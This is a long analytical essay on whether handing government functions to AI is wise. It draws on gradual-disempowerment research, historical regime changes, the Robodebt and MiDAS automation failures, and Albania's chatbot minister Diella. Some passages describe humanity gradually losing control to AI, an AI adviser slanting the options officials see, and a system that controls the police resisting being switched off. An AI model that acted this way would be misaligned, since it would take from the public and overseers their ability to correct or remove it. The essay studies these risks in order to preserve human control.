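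Ciccone (2001), in a reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, shows why a reform's survival can be a less reliable sign. People move into whatever the reform rewards, then vote to protect their new position. Suppose an official has two years left to work, at 50 a year. If an AI system takes over, her old job will pay 40 a year, but she can spend 25 on retraining and earn 60 a year maintaining the system. Over the two years, she would make 95 by retraining, 80 by staying in her old job, and 100 if the AI never took over, so she opposes the handover. If it happens anyway, she retrains. A year later, reversing the handover would cut her pay from 60 to 50, so she votes to keep the system. Ciccone finds that the same effect can occur even without a retraining cost.

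A majority can therefore defend a delegation of power that has left most of its members worse off. Jedlička imagines an "AI-loyalist" bloc of AI companies, their employees and their suppliers, with the money and political power to protect the system. He also expects people who lose their jobs or their independence to organise against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may organise better than the textile workers did, but a strike works only if somebody still needs the strikers' labour.

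### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that humanity could lose control through "gradual disempowerment", without any AI system seizing power. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because institutions need them to function. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, and a company needs workers and customers. That reason weakens as AI replaces people in these roles. Losses of influence in one area can also cause losses in another, since economic power affects culture and politics, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

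David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, explained the political part to Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. He expects that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and could protest all day, governments would restrict protest, and could do so more easily because the economy would no longer depend on people moving about freely. Voters might keep electing politicians who promised human oversight, but competition with other states would stop those politicians from delivering it.

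Competition can make a delegation hard to withdraw even if everyone regrets it. Suppose two rival states each score 10 while humans make their military decisions. If only one automates, it scores 12 and its rival scores 4. If both automate, each scores 6. Each state scores higher by automating, whether or not the other does, so both automate and end up at 6. Either could legally return to human decisions, but it would fall to 4 if it did so alone, so they have to return together.

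*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, is optimistic about this kind of agreement because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them where they were heading. One of the replies collected in *Also very rough response* points out that these states and companies would still have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and there is no clearly correct way to do that.

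The critique's main objection is that people would still own the AI systems and receive the income from them. It argues that power would therefore probably end up with a small number of owners and officials. Its rough guess is that either this or a disaster caused by badly aligned AI is about ten times as likely as well-aligned AI leaving every human powerless. Another reply is that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the monarch, who once had a large say in setting and spending them but now has almost none. A reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was overthrown. The history supports the reader, and suggests that the people who run states and AI companies would notice if they were losing control, and resist.

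Ordinary citizens have less reason to find this comforting, because if nobody needs their work, they have little leverage over a few dozen human owners either. The critique also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. That is true early on, but they would have to respond while their labour still mattered, which may be before most of them saw any harm.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) doubts that humans were ever in control. It argues that an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, though societies rarely unite against anyone but extreme criminals. It expects AI systems to unite against humans just as rarely, because those in China and America are unlikely to collude. But the argument Kulveit and colleagues make requires only that AI systems replace people, not that they collude. An individual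 is also safe partly because he has the same rights as millions of others whom the state does need.

Jedlička's criticism is more damaging. He argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens it but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as public anger, strikes and new laws. He also expects countries to take different paths, which would let people learn from a neighbour's mistake. Neither side has measured how strong these forces are. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small share of the income from a machine economy.

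### How a system can influence the decision to keep it

Using an AI system can unintentionally make it look better by making people worse at working without it. Before the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. A hospital manager who compared only the two later figures would conclude that AI raised detection by about three points. If working with AI caused the decline in unaided detection, the AI looked useful partly because doctors had become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could explain some of the benefit reported in randomised trials.

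The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so this may not have happened in Poland. But it could happen wherever people compare an AI system with what humans can do now, rather than with what they could do before they delegated the work. The low-baseline argument would then become more convincing the longer a country relied on AI, even if the AI never improved.

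Politicians may also ask the system whether they should keep it. Duvenaud expects them to rely on AI so heavily that they become little more than its mouthpieces, although he thinks voters might at first feel better represented. An adviser that frames the options can gain real authority over the decision, and officials who no longer did the work themselves would struggle to notice if its account were slanted.

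### Systems that people have switched off

Governments have withdrawn automated systems, sometimes quickly. When England cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, an algorithm helped set school-leavers' A-level grades. The authorities abandoned it that August, four days after publishing the results. They could act so fast because schools had already submitted teachers' assessments, which most students then received instead. Australia also ended Robodebt, its unlawful automated scheme for claiming back welfare payments.

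These cases are good evidence that people can take back a limited grant of power. Each system did one job in a country with courts, newspapers and elections, and its victims could tell that something was wrong. A system that also ran the courts, or whose mistakes nobody noticed, would be much harder to remove.

Mullainathan argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He had helped study an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It underestimated how ill black patients were because it predicted medical spending, and hospitals spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Changing what the algorithm predicted reduced the bias by 84%, while nobody has found such a direct way to correct prejudice among thousands of employers.

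He is right that software can be easier to correct, provided somebody can inspect it and wants to fix it. But correcting a system leaves its authority in place. After each failure, repairing the system will usually be cheaper than rebuilding the old office, so the government may sensibly choose the repair every time, while the people who could have run the old office retire.

### Testing the way back

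The most convincing evidence that people can take back a delegated power is that they have already done so. Before the AI system starts, the benefits agency could record how quickly and accurately its caseworkers decide claims. A year later, an outside body would choose a few districts at random and switch the system off there for a month without warning. Staff would decide every claim without help from other districts, since no district could spare any in a national failure. Reviewers would compare the staff's backlog and mistakes with the original record and with limits set in advance. If caseworkers used to get 10% of claims wrong, reviewers would need to check about 700 claims from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%.

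The agency must compare its staff with the original record, because comparing them only with the AI could repeat the hospital manager's mistake. It would also have to repeat the test regularly and whenever it gave the system more work, since a good result now is weak evidence about the staff it will have in five years.

If a government manages well for a month without the system, that shows withdrawal is practical, but not that politicians would go through with it. The law could make the system's authority expire on a fixed date, so that its supporters have to win a vote to keep it. The legislature should base that vote on evidence that neither the system nor its supplier has prepared. Even then, a legislature that has renewed every delegation has not shown that it can refuse one. It could begin by taking back a small task while plenty of people still know how to do it.

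Nobody could run this test on a complete handover, because the test requires someone outside the system with the authority to switch it off. A system that controlled the police could also resist being switched off in ways that a claims system could not.

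## What happened when failing governments were replaced

People have overthrown, invaded and reformed so many failing governments that advocates of drastic change can find a supporting example in post-war Japan, and opponents can find one in Cambodia. Base rates are a fairer starting point because they show how often each result followed across all cases of a kind.

### Coups against dictators

Few people would defend a dictatorship as a good baseline, so coups against dictators are a natural test of these arguments. In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues examined 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015. They define a coup as a successful, unconstitutional attempt by soldiers or other insiders to remove the person in charge. The new leaders may keep the old regime under a different head, set up a new dictatorship or allow democracy. In Niger, coups led to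 new dictatorships in 1974 and 1996 and to democracy in 1999 and 2010.

Before 1990, 14% of successful coups against dictators led to democracy within two years. From 1990 to 2015, 40% did, perhaps because foreign donors threatened to suspend aid to governments that would not hold elections. But half the coups in the later period produced a new dictatorship.

These shares don't show what the coups caused, because some of the dictatorships would have fallen anyway. Derpanopoulos and colleagues therefore compared each dictatorship with itself, to see whether it was more likely to end soon after a coup than at other times. A recent coup raised the chance of a new dictatorship by 19% during the Cold War and by 27% afterwards. The link between coups and democracy was not statistically significant in either period. The political scientist Michael Miller reanalysed the data and disputed the method,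 because comparing several dictatorships in the same country can give a different answer. The evidence that coups bring new dictators is therefore firmer than the evidence that they fail to bring democracy.

A gamble that usually fails may still be worth taking. Suppose the old dictatorship is worth 0, democracy 60 and a new, harsher dictatorship −20. With the shares of each outcome since 1990, a coup is worth 14 on average. But if a fifth of these dictatorships would have become democracies over the same period without a coup, waiting is worth 12, and the coup gains only two points. If the harsher dictatorship is worth −30, the coup is worth 9, which is less than waiting.

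Derpanopoulos and colleagues found that repression was higher in the year after a coup that installed a new dictatorship than in the year before. In Guinea, some citizens welcomed Captain Dadis Camara's coup in December 2008 as a relief from the old regime, but nine months later security forces killed more than 150 protesters. Since the Cold War, repression has fallen after coups that led to democracy. In a separate count of government killings around 49 coup attempts since 1989, killings fell after only one attempt, although the increases varied too much to be statistically certain.

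### Governments that foreigners removed

*Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which one government forced out the leader of another country. Governments don't choose their targets at random, so a low success rate might only show that they choose hard cases. The study therefore compared the targets with similar countries where no foreign power had removed the leader. On average, the targets made little progress towards democracy compared with the others, and were no more likely to become stable democracies. Intervention by a democracy worked no better than intervention by a dictatorship.

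Removing a leader while leaving the rest of the regime in place had the worst record. Interveners who also built new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, did better, but only where the country already had a developed economy, little ethnic division or some experience of democracy. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, suspects that a different list of cases would make these efforts look more successful. The existing list leaves out United Nations peacekeeping missions, after which several countries became stable democracies. It also leaves out failed attempts to overthrow a government, and including those would make the efforts look less successful.

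The Hoover Institution gives a bleaker count, in which only one of more than 35 American interventions in developing countries since the Second World War was followed by a stable democracy within ten years. The one success is Colombia after 1989, when the United States joined the fight against the drug trade, but Colombia had already held elections for decades.

Civil war is a more serious danger than a lack of democracy. *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay by Downes in Bunk, reports that more than 40% of countries whose regimes are changed by a foreign power have a civil war within ten years. Many of these countries were already unstable, so the interventions did not cause all of the wars. But *Catastrophic Success* (Downes 2023) uses two centuries of cases and finds that regime change does make civil war more likely.

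Downes and Monten point out in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that weak and poor countries are the easiest for outsiders to take over and also the least likely to become democracies afterwards. This is a problem for the low-baseline argument in general. The break-even formula treats the baseline and the chance of disaster as independent, but the weaknesses that make a country's government bad can also make its replacement fail.

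If success is worth 60 and disaster −1,000, a country with a baseline of 20 should switch only if the risk of disaster is below 3.8%. For a country with a baseline of 0, the limit is 5.7%. If strong courts and a competent civil service keep the first country's risk at 3%, while the second faces 6%, only the better-governed country should switch.

### Revolutions

The political scientist Mark Beissinger discusses his list of 345 revolutionary episodes in RevDem's *Revolutions have succeeded more often in our time* (2022). The most common kind today is what he calls the urban civic revolution, in which huge crowds fill the centre of a capital until the government falls. These revolutions usually increase political freedom and government accountability, though not to the level of the average electoral democracy, and the gains tend to shrink over time. Corruption stays almost the same, because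 the new leaders inherit the old state and its corrupt relationships.

People who agree on little except removing a ruler can gather in large numbers within days, but they struggle to govern together. In Democracy Paradox's *Mark Beissinger on Contemporary Urban Civic Revolutions* (2022), Beissinger gives the example of Ukraine's Orange Revolution, which lasted 17 days in 2004. The government it brought to power soon fell apart, its opponents returned to power, and Ukrainians revolted again over similar issues ten years later.

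Social revolutions, which try to transform the class structure of a whole society, change far more. Beissinger finds that they created order and greater equality, but also greatly reduced political freedom and increased political killing. Of the dictatorships that grew out of violent social revolutions since 1900, 71% lasted at least 30 years, compared with 19% of other dictatorships. Fighting off their enemies left many of the revolutionary dictatorships with united leaders and loyal armies, and destroyed the organisations that might have challenged them. A replacement powerful enough to transform a failing society is therefore likely to be hard to remove.

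Revolutions can also damage an economy. Matta, Bleaney and Appleton (2021), in *The economic impact of political instability and mass civil protest*, studied 48 political crises between 1970 and 2011, including coups and major constitutional changes. They compared each country with a weighted combination of other countries that matched its economic path before the crisis. In the 38 crises with mass protests, output per person usually fell at once and, on average, had not recovered five years later. The other ten crises usually had no significant effect. The protests may not have caused the losses, since people are more likely to protest in a deep crisis, and the results varied considerably between countries.

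The same method shows Iran falling persistently behind after its 1979 revolution, in income per person and in legal limits on its rulers. International sanctions and a war with Iraq followed, so it is hard to say how much of the loss the new government caused.

Five years may be too short to judge changes that lead to democracy. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2014) estimates that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% in the long run. That is a good reason to accept some early losses, provided the upheaval does end in democracy.

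### What French armies left behind in Germany

After 1792, French armies imposed radical reforms on parts of Germany. They abolished guilds and serfdom, weakened the privileges of the nobility and introduced a legal code that made people equal before the law. Burke would have expected little good from this. Acemoglu and Cantoni (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, compared territories the French had controlled with territories they had not. They measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

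In 1850, the territories the French had controlled still showed no clear benefit. By 1900, about 44% of their people lived in towns, compared with 36% in similar territories elsewhere in western Germany. After adjusting for lasting differences between the territories, Acemoglu and Cantoni estimate that 19 years of French rule added about 12 percentage points to the share living in towns by 1900. The estimate is imprecise because the main comparison covers only 13 territories, and the effect is no longer statistically significant if small territories count as much as large ones. *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, concludes more cautiously that the evidence doesn't support the view that evolved institutions are inherently better than designed ones.

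This is good evidence against distrusting all radical reform. But the reforms mainly took power away from guilds, nobles and clergy, who had been stopping other people from working and trading as they wished. The French had also lost control of these territories by 1815. In the Rhineland, people who had gained from the new laws fought successfully to keep them. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers returned and tried to reverse the reforms, so the guilds did not finally disappear until the 1860s.

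The gains also came late. People who lived through the invasion suffered war and plunder, and hardly any of them were alive when the towns began to grow faster. Benefits that reached their great-grandchildren don't easily support the argument that the living have little to lose.

### Why desperate societies get dangerous plans

The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott studied large state plans that went badly wrong in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He argued that the worst disasters combine four conditions:

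1. The state simplifies nature and society into categories that officials can record and control, such as standard plots of land or fixed surnames.
2. Its planners have a "high-modernist" ideology, meaning great confidence that they can use science to redesign society.
3. An authoritarian government is willing and able to force the plan on people.
4. Society is too weak to resist.

Scott's first example shows how long a simplified plan can appear to work. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single kind of tree, which were easy to count and cut. The first generation grew very well, partly because it was using up the rich soil the old forest had left. Later generations grew much less, and the damage took about a century to become clear.

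The fourth condition matters most for the low-baseline argument. Scott observed that war, revolution and economic collapse often weaken a society's ability to resist, while making people more willing to accept a new order. The crisis that makes a drastic plan attractive can therefore also remove the people who would have noticed its faults and stopped it. In the 1970s, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages. The scheme badly damaged farming but was much less deadly than Soviet collectivisation, a difference Scott attributed partly to a weaker state and to peasants who could evade its orders.

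Scott chose failures, so his book can't show how often plans that meet his conditions succeed. The French reforms in Germany came from confident reformers backed by an army, and they seem to have worked. An important difference is that abolishing a guild lets weavers decide how to weave, whereas the planners of a village decide where farmers live and how they farm.

People may also demand drastic action in a crisis. In 1996 the political scientist Kurt Weyland asked why presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Peru adopted harsh economic programmes, and why so many voters supported them. He drew on Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people who face losses take risks they would otherwise refuse. Prices in Peru rose by more than 7,000% in 1990, so carrying on as before looked like a certain loss. Chile had better prospects, and its government made more cautious changes.

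Weyland's theory helps explain why people gamble, but it isn't a test of whether the gambles were good. When prices are doubling every two months, a calm person might also prefer almost any plan to none. The results varied. Argentina and Peru ended their hyperinflation. Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, froze most of the country's bank savings in 1990, but high inflation soon returned.

Brazil's Congress impeached President Fernando Collor in 1992. That same year, Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed his country's Congress, which could have dismissed him, and he stayed in office until 2000. The closure had wide public support, partly because Peruvians were understandably grateful for the end of hyperinflation.

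### Five replacements

**China's Great Leap Forward** met all four of Scott's conditions. China was very poor in 1957, but its harvests and life expectancy had been improving since the civil war ended in 1949, so the baseline was better than its poverty suggested. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged almost all rural households into about 26,000 communes. It took away private plots, made people eat in communal canteens, and moved millions of workers from the fields to projects such as making steel in small furnaces.

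Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the state took grain based on these false figures. Grain output fell by more than a quarter between 1958 and 1960. Most estimates of the famine's death toll range from 15 million to 45 million. The government had punished hundreds of thousands of critics in 1957. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began another campaign against dissent. Deaths peaked the following year.

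Chinese officials began to restore private plots and import grain in 1960 and 1961, so the policy was partly reversible. But the Communist Party remained in power, and the communes survived in a weaker form until Mao's successors dismantled them after his death in 1976. A government that people could dismiss might have stopped the famine much sooner.

Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq was a far lower baseline than most governments people want to replace. His forces killed at least 50,000 Kurds in 1988 and crushed uprisings in 1991. The American-led invasion of 2003 removed his government, and within weeks the occupation authority barred senior members of his party from public jobs and dissolved the army. Hundreds of thousands of men with military training lost their salaries, and ministries lost many experienced managers.

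A violent conflict between Sunni and Shia Iraqis followed. Downes and Monten reported that more than 100,000 civilians, by conservative estimates, and about 4,500 American military personnel died in the first decade. They judged that Iraq was barely more democratic in 2013 than before the invasion. Iraqis have since chosen several parliaments in competitive elections, and many of them value those elections highly. However, when American officials decided that they had dismissed too many people, they could reinstate individuals but not restore the army or the ministries those people had worked for.

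**Japan** is the best case for a drastic replacement. By August 1945, its military-led government had lost a war that killed about three million Japanese and many millions elsewhere in Asia. American occupiers dissolved the armed forces, wrote most of a new constitution in about a week, gave women the vote, and transferred much of the farmland from landlords to tenants. Japan became a stable, prosperous democracy.

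The occupiers governed mainly through Japan's existing civil service, so they did not have to rebuild pensions, schools and food rationing from nothing. Japan also had an industrial economy, few ethnic divisions and earlier experience of elections and parliaments, all conditions that Downes and Monten found to favour success. Japanese voters have been free to amend the constitution since the occupation ended in 1952 and have never done so, which is evidence of its worth.

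Japan's case is also unusual because the old government could not have continued after the surrender in 1945. The real alternatives were different kinds of occupation and reform, so someone who cites Japan to justify removing a government that could still improve is using the wrong baseline.

Officers in **Georgia's traffic police** used to buy their jobs and earn the money back by stopping drivers and demanding bribes. In 2004, after a peaceful revolution, President Mikheil Saakashvili's government dismissed the whole force, roughly 15,000 people. Georgia had no traffic police until that August, when a smaller patrol force took over with new recruits and much higher pay. By 2010, hardly any Georgians reported paying bribes to traffic officers.

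This case passes the "little to lose" test because a short time without traffic police was not much worse than having police who robbed drivers. It is also an exception to Beissinger's finding that urban civic revolutions leave corruption almost unchanged, perhaps because the new government removed the corrupt officials as well as the president. If the roads had become more dangerous, the government could have rehired officers within weeks.

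Saakashvili's government pursued less admirable policies with the same energy. The prison population more than tripled, and videos of guards abusing prisoners helped his party lose the 2012 election. Voters were able to remove the government and still keep the honest traffic police. But later governments have used the police against protesters, so ending petty bribery did not stop rulers from misusing the force.

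**El Salvador** is the hardest of the five to judge, because the benefits came quickly and the greatest danger may still lie ahead. It had more than 100 killings per 100,000 people in 2015, one of the highest rates in the world. The rate had fallen to about 18 by 2021. After gangs killed 87 people in three days in March 2022, the legislature declared a state of emergency that suspended important legal rights, and has renewed it more than 40 times. Police have arrested more than 85,000 people in a country of about six million.

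Official figures show 114 killings in El Salvador in 2024, or 1.9 per 100,000 people, although they exclude people killed by the security forces. Most of the fall since 2015 came before the emergency, so comparing 2024 with the worst year gives the emergency too much credit. Still, the country had about 1,000 fewer killings in 2024 than in 2021, a very large benefit for a small country. But rights groups have counted more than 400 deaths in custody, and President Nayib Bukele said in 2024 that the authorities had released 8,000 innocent people.

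Bukele's supporters in the legislature replaced the top constitutional judges and the attorney general in May 2021. The new judges let him run for a second consecutive term, despite a constitutional ban, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits. Killings had already fallen by then, so even if the old judges would have blocked the emergency, as his supporters could argue, that doesn't justify abolishing term limits. Salvadorans can still vote, but if they want to remove Bukele and he refuses to go, they will depend on judges his party chose.

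### What separated the good outcomes from the bad

The better outcomes in these cases depended more on how much of the state survived the change than on how bad things were at the start. Iraq and Japan both had terrible governments, and China's disaster began while conditions were improving. Japan kept a working civil service, and Georgia replaced one service while the rest of the state kept operating. Iraq lost much of its government at once and had to build a new one during an armed conflict.

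Results also depended on whether people could report that a policy was failing and force a response. Chinese officials hid the famine because telling the truth could end their careers. Georgian voters punished their government for abusing prisoners. American officials in occupied Japan could change their plans as they learned more because they didn't have to defend every early decision.

El Salvador shows that a government can achieve a great deal quickly while removing the checks on itself. Popper's followers should admit this, because their argument is about what happens when such a government later makes a serious mistake. Voters who reward the early success may not discover for years what they have given up.

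Five cases can't establish a general rule, and someone else might have chosen Rwanda or South Korea. But the wider studies support part of the pattern. Foreign intervention works better where a country already has the conditions for democracy, and the German territories benefited from reforms that stayed in place after the people who imposed them left.

### How far this bears on AI

None of these societies handed power to a machine, so their history is poor evidence of how well an AI system would govern. The 50% share of coups that lead to new dictatorships, for example, is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI government would become tyrannical. Coup leaders are ambitious enough to seize power, and they often repress others because they fear another coup. An AI system that a parliament had appointed might not have that fear. Foreign occupiers fail partly through ignorance, and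 a system trained on a country's records could know much more about it than the Americans knew about Iraq.

The evidence about societies applies to AI better than the evidence about rulers does. A country without independent courts, newspapers or an organised opposition will struggle to correct any replacement government, human or artificial. If its civil service has collapsed, it will also have fewer people who can check an AI system's work or take over when it fails. The same conditions that make a country want help from AI may therefore make the AI harder to control.

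An advocate of AI government could answer Scott that planners simplified society because their offices could not handle the detail. An AI system might consider every farm separately, without needing a standard plot. This is a good reply to his first condition, but it doesn't help with knowledge that people keep to themselves. A system that relied on Chinese officials' harvest reports in 1958 would have received the same false figures. It might have detected that some of the claimed yields were impossible, but many people in China also knew this and were afraid to say so.

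The Chinese communes ended after Mao died, the French left Germany, and the Americans left Japan. An AI system would not die or go home, so a country would have to arrange in advance how to remove it. Georgia's traffic police reform is the closest parallel to a cautious use of AI, because the government replaced one failing service, could see within months whether the change had worked, and still had to stand for election.

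## What happened when machines replaced human decisions

Governments, companies and hospitals have already given machines some decisions that people used to make. These cases are closer to rule by AI than coups and invasions are, although each involved one task rather than a whole government. To learn from them, we need to know how well people did the task before, how much authority the machine had, and who could overrule it.

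### Australia's Robodebt

Australians on unemployment benefits must report what they earn each fortnight, and the benefit falls as their earnings rise. Some people report too little, by mistake or on purpose. The welfare department looked for them by comparing their reports with tax records. Those records usually showed only a year's total, so an official usually had to ask for payslips or contact an employer before deciding that somebody owed money. Staff could complete about 20,000 of these checks a year, far fewer than the number of mismatches.

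From 2015 the government automated this work in a scheme later known as Robodebt. A program divided each person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the department asked for an explanation. People who could not prove their real earnings, sometimes from several years earlier, were told they owed a debt calculated from the average.

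Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports earning nothing in those 13 fortnights. The program spreads her wages over the whole year at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and they seldom need unemployment benefits for part of a year.

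By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, as many as its staff had previously handled in a year. Even if both methods had wrongly accused 5% of people, manual checks would have harmed 1,000 people a year, and automated checks would have harmed 52,000 at that pace. The automated error rate was almost certainly higher, because the department had removed the step in which officials looked for payslips. The old process was bad at recovering money for the government, but this did little harm to the people Robodebt later pursued.

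Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averages. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled the same way. Each ruling cancelled only the debt of the person who had complained, and the department did not appeal to a court, which could have ruled against the method itself. Other people therefore kept receiving the same kind of debt. The government stopped relying on averages in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

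A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money, agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and that it had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. Two mothers told the commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

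Robodebt relied on dividing by 26, not on artificial intelligence, so it is poor evidence about how accurate an AI system would be. A good language model could probably have explained what was wrong with the method. But officials had already heard this from their own lawyers and still went ahead with the scheme, which promised the government large savings.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment insurance. In October 2013 its unemployment agency replaced an ageing computer system with one called MiDAS and cut about a third of its staff. MiDAS compared people's claims with employers' records. When the two did not match, it sent a questionnaire to the person's online account, asking among other things whether they had meant to deceive the agency. Many people had found work and no longer checked these accounts. If someone did not answer within ten days, MiDAS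 could record a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case.

Some of the disagreements arose only because employers reported wages by the quarter and MiDAS could spread them evenly over 13 weeks, as Robodebt spread a year's wages over 26 fortnights. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Findings of fraud rose about fivefold.

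The state later reviewed the cases from the system's first two years. MiDAS had decided 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those findings were wrong. Officials had taken some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

Human involvement seems to have helped a lot, though a process that wrongly accuses people of fraud 44% of the time is still terrible. That figure doesn't fairly measure how officials performed before 2013, because these officials were working on cases MiDAS had flagged and were under pressure from having fewer staff. They may also have received different kinds of cases.

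A program can classify most people correctly even when most of the people it flags for fraud are innocent. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, and a program catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones. It will flag 180 guilty people and 980 innocent ones, so 84% of the people it flags will be innocent. An agency can use such a program to choose which files an official should read, but the program becomes dangerous when its flags decide cases without that review.

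People who appealed and their lawyers discovered the pattern. They sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automatic findings of fraud that August. It eventually refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that the victims, some of whom had gone bankrupt by then, could also sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

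### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's case is a better test of the low-baseline argument than Robodebt or MiDAS, because its government promised to replace corrupt officials, whereas those systems replaced slow ones.

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a chatbot shown as an animated woman in traditional dress, would be the minister responsible for public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes a plan for Diella to assess every bid independently. Rama joked that Diella had no cousins to favour, but he also called the chatbot his daughter and "very loyal to her father". Loyalty to the prime minister is less reassuring in an official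 who is supposed to be independent.

Diella had launched that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for public services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft. AKSHI runs the state's digital systems and buys a lot of technology from private companies.

In December 2025 a court put AKSHI's director and deputy director under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders, Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported. Prosecutors allege that the group used threats and violence to make competitors drop their appeals, and that other companies submitted sham bids. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) also reports allegations that kickbacks were paid in cash hidden in wine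 boxes, and that a businessman who had challenged more than a dozen tenders was kidnapped. Courts or prosecutors have ordered more than €40 million in property and money seized.

Nobody has proved these allegations, and none of the accused had been indicted by August 2026. The suspect tenders did not include the one for Diella's development. By July the former director had left house arrest and only had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She was still under investigation in October, when Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that she had visited the prosecutors again.

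As of late 2026, Diella does not decide who wins public contracts. In January, *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* (Jakes) reported that it helped people apply for services and would soon summarise bids. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) described it as technically still a chatbot and quoted an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it had become anything more. AI was still not being used in procurement in October, when Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that the economy minister planned to start in the autumn. The government's own report, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives her target as the autumn of the following year.

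Rama presented a new system of centralised procurement on 17 November. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says technology will support every step while people continue to make the decisions. Diella is supposed to oversee the drafting of technical requirements, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. It would also assemble a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so businesses would not have to collect the documents themselves. But Rama said the government was only now ready to start building the system. Kokonozi (2026) reported the same day, in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*, that a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella.

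Fourteen months later, the promise to take decisions away from people has become a plan to give them better advice, which is more sensible. However, officials who receive a machine's evaluation of every bid may simply sign it, and they could then blame the machine for a bad contract.

Rama also argued in November that Albanian procurement is better than its reputation. The share of state purchases negotiated directly with a supplier, without competition, fell from 31% in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are a good guide, ordinary reform achieved most of the improvement before the state used AI in any tender, and the baseline that was supposed to justify an AI minister was already rising.

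Tender records may not be a good guide, because a tender counts as competitive even if two of its three bidders are shams or its losers withdrew their appeals under threat. Prosecutors say the group used both methods at AKSHI. An AI system that learned from the same records would probably miss them too, unless it also had outside evidence, such as who owns the companies or how often they lose to one another.

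### Did a failing system choose its own replacement badly?

In practice, failing institutions have to choose, pay for and supervise the system that replaces their decisions, though the low-baseline argument usually treats that system as if it came from outside. If the institutions are corrupt or incompetent, we might expect them to do these jobs badly too, so a low baseline would tend to come with a poor replacement.

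Albania's experience supports part of this claim. The government had Diella, an AI minister meant to be incorruptible, built by an agency that reports directly to the prime minister and whose leaders are now suspected of corruption. Six months after Diella's appointment, Anliker wrote in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that it was unclear who programmed and supervised it, what data and criteria it used, and who would be legally responsible for a wrong decision. Diella's code is not public. The government says that Diella's decisions will be open to audit, but it has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders. Jakes notes that the accusations have led people to ask whether someone could program an AI minister to ignore evidence of corruption.

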